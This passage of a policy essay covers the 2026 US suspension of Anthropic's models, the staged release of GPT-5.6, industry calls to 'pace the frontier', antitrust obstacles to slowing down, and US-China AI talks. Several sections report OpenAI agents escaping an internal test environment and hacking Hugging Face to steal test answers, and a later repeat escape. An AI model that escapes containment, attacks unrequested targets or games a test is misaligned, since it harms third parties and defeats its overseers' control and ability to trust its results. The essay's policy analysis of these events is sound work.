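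The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct their source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic. He thinks that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks, but that a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

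An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. The episode therefore shows that the government could make a company obey, but not that a court would have upheld a year-long halt. Congress could settle that question by explicitly giving the government the power to impose one. In July, two members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

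### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed named American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

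Lutnick's final letter, which Spencer Fane analyses, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to find and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

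The announced terms do not restrict foreign access, although that was the legal ground for the order. Export law seems to have given the government a convenient way to get a safeguard fixed and gain a say in future releases.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

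| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to get a licence, on pain of criminal penalties | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then named American organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved partners |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days |
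| How it ended | New filter and commitments, with the threat of renewed controls | General release after government testing and "many changes" |

OpenAI complied without an order, though it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It is hard to judge how freely OpenAI agreed, because its main rival had just lost two products. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process.

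Some observers suspected that the June order was a vendetta against Anthropic, because the government had blacklisted the company earlier in 2026 for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about the models' capabilities too, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

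### Halting deployment and halting development

The June order stopped the deployment of two models, meaning customers could no longer use them, but it barely affected development, the research and training that produce models.

Even so, the suspension disproves the broad claim that restraint is infeasible. A government took a leading company's best models off the market within hours, without a new law or new technology. That government had also seemed unlikely to act. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts the order with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach to AI model exports. Political opposition to restraint, which can look fixed, gave way within days once officials saw a specific danger.

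The halt was easy to enforce because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud providers controlled, so nobody had to find and seize copies. If people had already downloaded the weights, a letter to the developer could not have recalled them. The halt was also easy to verify, because any customer could see that Fable 5 had stopped answering. It would be harder to verify that a training run had stopped.

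Nothing in the order limited training. Anthropic announced another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time Fable 5 returned, according to its *Newsroom* page. A suspension might speed up development for a while, since chips that no longer serve customers can train the next model. Anthropic was so short of compute that it had planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions. When it reversed that plan in July, Willison (2026) wondered in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* whether it would have to train less. There's no evidence that the suspension led Anthropic to train more, and many customers probably switched to its older models, which also need chips.

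The part of the order that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models could have slowed research. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude the people needed to fix the safeguards. Over time, it would also have made foreign researchers harder to recruit, though some would have gone to work for rivals or in other countries.

Restricting releases also does little about models a company uses internally. In July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system had broken out of an internal test environment. The two systems then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI never intended to release the stronger system, so a rule on public releases would not have covered it.

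Other developers also continued their work. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and the order did not apply to Chinese companies. Eighteen days is too short to learn whether a halt would hold, because workarounds can take longer. China's SMIC needed up to a year to get around part of the chip controls.

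### Whether capability moved elsewhere

The Australian Institute of International Affairs, whose sceptical reading of the chip controls appeared earlier, applies the same reasoning to the suspension. It notes that Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability. But those systems had this ability before the order, so the halt didn't cause it to move to them. Anthropic's tests suggest that officials chose a poor target, since withdrawing one model achieves little if its competitors can do the same thing.

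The abilities that set Mythos 5 apart would be a better test. Officials also held back GPT-5.6, the nearest American equivalent. The argument is stronger for foreign developers, which Washington can't order to stop. Fortune (2026) suggested that customers abroad might gradually turn to domestic models. The events of June don't contradict Goldstein's view that a global pause would need China.

Sacks objected on different grounds. He had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that America was in a race it had to win by being "pro-innovation", and that it would abandon this strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). His argument that restraint would harm America assumes that restraint is possible.

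Lawyers mostly drew the opposite conclusion to the sceptics. Spencer Fane calls the episode a "proof of concept" for how the administration may use its power over AI, and Rozenshtein describes a "global kill switch" for which Congress needs to set standards. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent law. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can make a model immune to jailbreaks. That would be true if officials insisted on perfect safeguards, but they accepted a fix for one jailbreak technique and cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks.

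There is little evidence of how much harm the suspension caused. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, but does not measure the harm. When the controls ended, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's valuation 90 days later from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. By this estimate, the suspension mainly increased the risk of a very low valuation.

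Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cause it to lose revenue and customers in the future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Competition affected Anthropic that summer. Willison thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps the Chinese model Kimi 3, forced it to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. But this happened after the models had returned, and OpenAI's launch would have put pressure on Anthropic anyway. To separate the effect of the suspension from that of competition, researchers would need weekly figures on how many customers left during the suspension and how many came back. A halt of several months would probably have driven away more customers, because businesses would have had time to rebuild their products around another company's model.

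## The American dispute over slowing down in autumn 2026

By July 2026 the American government had used whatever legal powers it could find to force one company's models offline and persuade another to delay a release. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop better tools.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace people's ability to control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan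 that "they don't want a pause".

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatories at 1,224. Many were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, the most prominent critic of the 2025 superintelligence statement, had since joined OpenAI and also signed. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. A count from the first evening found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, though some employees may not have seen the letter in time.

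OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. This is a claim of infeasibility, but the signatories treat the obstacle as one that governments can remove. So many people probably signed partly because the request was modest. Soares of MIRI thought it too modest and criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2 percent or 90 percent.

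### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

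He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

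Amodei says that pacing means companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He says it does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who must act | What Amodei says stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Nothing stops Anthropic, which committed at once, but governments should make the others match it |
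| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries | Some useful forms are "legally challenging" and need government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Compliance is hard to verify, and cooperation may be possible only to some extent |

Embedded evaluators would be outside experts, for example from the testing organisation METR, with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

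Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The comparison between evaluators and bank supervisors fails at present, since an evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot make the company fix it. Evaluators also cannot verify compliance with a speed limit until somebody sets one. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone, and its new commitment does not oblige it to slow down. Evaluators would still be useful, because any later agreement would need people who already knew how to inspect a frontier company.

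In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Yet he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. These are reasons to think a pause is undesirable, but none of them shows that it is infeasible. Coordinated pacing would need much the same agreement and inspections as a coordinated pause, and it could be harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge how fast a company was moving rather than whether it was training. Companies would lose less from pacing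 than from a pause, so they are more likely to accept it.

### Refusals in Washington

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. President Trump rejected them the next day. He said that the warnings were exaggerated, that "negative forces" were behind them and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that "we can put guardrails", so he was not saying that the government was unable to act. On 14 September he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. Trump's opposition is an obstacle for Amodei, but Trump could choose to drop it.

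Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that rushing to regulate would lose the race. Neither Amodei nor the July letter had proposed a moratorium, so his objection resembles the mistake Southwood describes of judging a different proposal from the one on offer. The worry about China still applies to pacing, but it weakens as the slowdown gets milder. Beijing had also dismissed the calls to slow down.

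David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, thought companies could already slow down. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He told Bloomberg that making safe products was a basic duty, and that companies should not demand an exemption from antitrust or liability law in return. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, adds that he was open to transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent.

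Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone. Altman says the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Fortune reported a second pause in September after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment again. But both pauses were responses to the company's own accidents, and they don't show that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals advanced, which is the problem the letter's signatories describe.

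Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability to make each company careful. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent ordinary harms whatever its rivals do. It works less well for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and victims can sue only after the damage. Strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026, so there will soon be some evidence of how much such rules change developers' behaviour.

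The administration's position later softened a little. On 19 September Trump said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar". Amodei says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### Would an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving reassurance about safety. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, who they say would get less for their money.

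Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others by asking whether the agreement harms competition, whether its benefits make up for the harm, and whether the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm. The law treats the possible ways of slowing AI very differently.

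| What companies do | Likely legal position |
| --- | --- |
| One company slows down by itself | Lawful under Section 1, which covers only agreements |
| Several jointly ask the government for limits | Lawful, because the Constitution protects petitions to the government |
| Several share safety findings or testing methods | Probably lawful if they don't also share prices or release plans |
| Several agree to train or release models more slowly | A serious risk of breaking the law |
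| Several obey a statute that limits them all | Lawful |

A 1969 case shows why the fourth row is risky. The Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies would be delaying capabilities for the sake of safety, rather than delaying a safety improvement, but they would still be competitors agreeing to innovate more slowly.

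The other case is closer to Amodei's argument, because one of the dangers he cites is a commercially driven "race to the bottom". A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would tempt them to do cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may not defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is unsafe, but they could more easily defend a shared safety standard that helped customers trust their products, even if meeting it took time.

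The subscribers' case looks weak so far. They accept that each company may slow down independently, and that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. Their evidence of an agreement is largely the July letter, which is a petition to the government, and public statements supporting an essay. Three days after the essay appeared, Leicht and Singer wrote that the rest of the industry had engaged little with the substance of Amodei's ideas. A signed agreement with dates and limits would make the subscribers' case much stronger.

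Lawyers disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. ProMarket warns that even a safety alliance in which companies share sensitive information risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether agreeing to slow the rollout of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates sharing safety research from agreeing on a pace of development.

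A waiver from the administration might not be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses even if the Justice Department told companies that it did not intend to challenge their agreement. In 1984 Congress limited the damages that registered research ventures can face, and it could give pacing agreements similar or stronger protection. The president may also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they make a voluntary agreement under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence. Medical suppliers used the act to coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic, but nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

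The simplest solution is a law that sets the pace of AI development, since companies that obey it don't need an agreement with each other. The legal obstacle to such an agreement is real, but Congress could remove it with an ordinary statute.

Officials have shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which went further than the narrow waiver Amodei requested. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's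 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

Despite his refusal, Hawley has backed limits on AI. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to stop companies deploying models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP unless they took part in a government testing programme. He objects to letting the companies set the limits themselves.

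### Anthropic's stock market listing

Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that it was not enough to make him delay the listing. Altman, by contrast, said safety concerns would keep OpenAI from going public until at least 2027.

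Anthropic listed on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Investors had read two essays in which its chief executive favoured slower development, and they bought the shares anyway. Perhaps they expected a slowdown to cost the company little, or didn't expect one to happen.

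The listing makes restraint harder in some ways. If Anthropic received all $81 billion and spent it on H100s at the 2025 price of about $30,000 each, it could buy 2.7 million chips, roughly equal to China's estimated AI compute. The estimate ignores buildings and power, but it shows how much investors have paid for growth. Many employees also now own publicly traded shares and would lose money if a slowdown lowered the price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit, and could choose to slow down if they were willing to see the share price fall.

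The other commercial suspicion is that the companies want a slowdown because it would help them. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and if every company has to slow down, the leaders keep their lead. This is a good reason not to let the leaders write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. A better test of their sincerity would be whether they accept rules that hurt leaders most, such as a limit on only the most capable models.

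A slowdown could also affect the wider economy. Axios links roughly 40 percent of the American stock market to AI. A slowdown that caused a crash could quickly lose public support, so a government might find it easier to slow AI development gradually.

### Polls and bills

In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of respondents said AI is developing too fast. The result is evidence against the claim that the public would never accept a slowdown. It agrees with the earlier polls by the Future of Life Institute and YouGov, and AP-NORC isn't a campaigning organisation.

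But people who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, schools or electricity bills, and could disagree about what to do. The pollsters did not ask whether they would accept slower medical progress, lower share prices or a smaller lead over China. The answers also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. For years, around nine in ten Americans have supported background checks for all gun sales, yet Congress has not required them. Polls would be more informative about policy if pollsters described a particular limit and its likely drawbacks, then asked whether a candidate's position on it would affect respondents' votes.

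Several bills are pending, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and major safety legislation as unlikely before a serious incident. The moratorium on data centres proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would restrain development most directly. Sanders has also told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause or face Senate action. The "AI Kill Switch Act" addresses emergencies, and legislators from both parties have begun work on transparency and audits, the measures Sacks would accept.

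Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

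The draft fits poorly with Amodei's public statements. In June he had said the government should be able to stop dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His company then lost two models for 18 days because of a Commerce Department letter, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. Under the draft, officials would probably have failed to block Fable 5, because weaker models could also do what had alarmed the officials.

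A requirement of imminent danger suits sudden threats better than gradual ones. AI that takes over more of its own development each month might not look like an imminent danger until very late. The speed limits in Amodei's November outline address this problem, and they go well beyond what the leaked draft reportedly contained. Anthropic may have drafted what it thought Congress would pass, or it may have wanted weaker rules than its chief executive describes in public. The text of its revised bill should help show which.

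### Slowing down at home first

In August the AI Futures Project set out four ways the American government could, without waiting for China, control how fast American companies develop AI. The options run from the simplest to the most demanding. Lifland and colleagues describe the ideas as tentative and say they spent less than a week on them.

1. The government orders a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. It could enforce this by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
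2. Companies must devote at least, say, 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which discourages them from using it to improve capabilities.
3. Companies may use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Companies must keep risk below a maximum that independent assessors judge them against, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

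The second option leaves 5 percent of compute for everything else, including training new models. Suppose a company has 70,000 chips and uses half of them for the 100-day training run in the opening section. With 5 percent, it would have 3,500 chips, and the run would take 1,000 days. But if the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that 5 percent would amount to 35,000 chips after about two and a half years. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

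Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best in theory, because a company could move quickly whenever it showed that doing so was safe. But the figure in their example, a risk of 1 percent a month, is alarmingly high because it adds up to more than 11 percent in a year. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, since nobody has observed such a catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues accept that the option is more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government because these judgements are subjective.

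They answer Johnson that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's model allows a rough test of this claim. In it, America is six months ahead, and China would need 12 months to catch up if America stopped. Those two figures imply that China could advance at only about a fifth of America's speed by itself, and that the rest of its speed comes from copying.

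If America then halved its speed, China would eventually slow to the same pace. The American lead would shrink from six months of progress to a little over two months, measured at the old speed. If America stopped completely, China would take the lead after a year. On these assumptions, the argument works for moderate pacing but fails for a long pause.

The result depends heavily on how much China copies. If China's own research could sustain half of America's present speed, halving the American pace would gradually eliminate the lead. Publishing the safety research under the second option could also help China, because some safety methods make models more capable.

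Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that "unilateral disarmament does not work", especially for a country already under cyberattack, and that Chinese hackers already use freely available models. This is a strong reason to keep giving defenders access to good models. The first two options would do that, since most or all compute would go to serving customers. But defenders would lack the stronger models that a faster pace would have produced, and this disadvantage would grow if foreign attackers' models kept improving.

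Domestic pacing avoids the hardest problem for an international treaty, because auditors could inspect American companies without any foreign government's consent. The legal authority for it is less certain, as the improvised export order in June showed, and the current president opposes it. A future government that wanted to slow down before China did would still need to know how far Chinese progress depends on American models.

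## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

Slowing American companies gains time, but the United States may eventually lose its lead if it slows down alone. A lasting slowdown would need China's cooperation, and people who think a slowdown is hopeless usually argue that China will not stop. Hassabis made a version of this argument when he explained why he hadn't signed the 2023 letter, and Speaker Johnson made another in September 2026.

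"China will not stop" can mean that Beijing doesn't want to slow down, that it would sign an agreement and then cheat, or that it would accept limits but not permanent second place. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Evidence of danger might persuade a government that doesn't want to slow down, inspections might deter one that plans to cheat, and better terms might win over one that refuses to stay behind.

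### Beijing's reply to the call for pacing

Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing would eventually require cooperation with China. He also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

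Stan points out that China's commerce ministry treated a company head's personal essay as if it were White House policy. But the American government restricted remote access two months later, so Beijing's suspicion was plausible.

Pairing a slowdown with chip controls makes some sense within Amodei's plan, because the controls make it harder for Chinese developers to overtake companies in democratic countries while those companies slow down together. But the same controls make his last step, a global agreement, harder to reach, because Beijing would struggle to distinguish his offer from a plan to keep China behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

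Chinese commentators also doubted that American companies meant to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to. In June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had noted that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause three days after filing to sell shares. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they also argued that outsiders could not verify a pause, that AI would pass through several generations while governments negotiated, and that no state wants to restrict its own capabilities. American sceptics make similar arguments about China.

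Qi's article and the commerce ministry's remarks appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of the government's official position than of what Chinese experts think in private. But neither ministry's reported remarks ruled out a slowdown that would bind both countries equally.

### Whether China wants limits

Chinese officials have endorsed control over AI for years. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Such statements are easy to make, and a government can want AI to stay under human control while building it as fast as possible.

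China's laws are better evidence, because they burden its own companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public AI services capable of shaping opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules are largely about political content, and they restrict deployment rather than training, since they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

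The Chinese government has also shown that it can halt a profitable activity. It approved no new video games from July 2021 to April 2022, and large companies had to wait. If it decided that a training run was dangerous, it could probably stop a known company more easily than Washington could.

Some prominent Chinese researchers want limits on development. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined Bengio and others in calling for "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has discussed AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. The center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) urges the two countries to work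 together on governing AI.

A Chinese national plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The head of Alibaba has said that his company is working towards superintelligence. A cap on frontier training would let China keep spreading existing models through its economy, but it would forbid Alibaba's pursuit of superintelligence.

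Nobody has tested which of these considerations would matter most. No American president has publicly offered Beijing a mutual limit on frontier development, and Trump has rejected the idea at home. Confident claims that China does or doesn't want to slow down therefore go beyond the evidence.

### Cheating and second place

A pledge on hacking is probably the closest precedent for how China might treat an informal promise about technology. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. By mid-2016 the security company FireEye had found a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, although the fall had begun before the agreement. In late 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war, a senior official at America's National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreed limits.

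The pledge had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about how a treaty with inspectors would fare. The failure does suggest that China won't keep a promise of this kind once relations worsen. China has similar grounds to distrust the United States, which left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

The claim that China won't accept second place has better support. In 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia. A Chinese official replied that China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to the level of China's, which was less than a tenth the size of the American one.

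But rising powers have sometimes accepted an inferior position for a while. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that America or Britain had. It could not have outbuilt the Americans, and in return America and Britain promised not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the agreement. A similar AI agreement might hold for ten years, which is longer than most advocates of a pause expect to need.

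How far an agreement would hold China back depends on what it limits. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The gap in compute is much wider, at roughly seven to one. Freezing each country's stock of chips would lock in China's disadvantage in compute. A cap on the size of a training run, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would apply equally to both countries and restrict the leader more. The objection about second place therefore applies to plans that preserve the American lead, and much less to a shared cap.

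### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

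Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and both governments published the results. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches it closely but adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

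Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The account from China's state news agency Xinhua, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

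| Meeting | What the governments wrote down | What officials only said | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for closer coordination and for AI to stay under human control; Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | What the guardrails are, and how the military agreement would work |

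Bessent described the military agreement in more than one way in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later spoke of launching a "major military operation". A rule about any decision would cover a drone choosing its own target, but a rule about launching major operations might require only that a general give the initial order.

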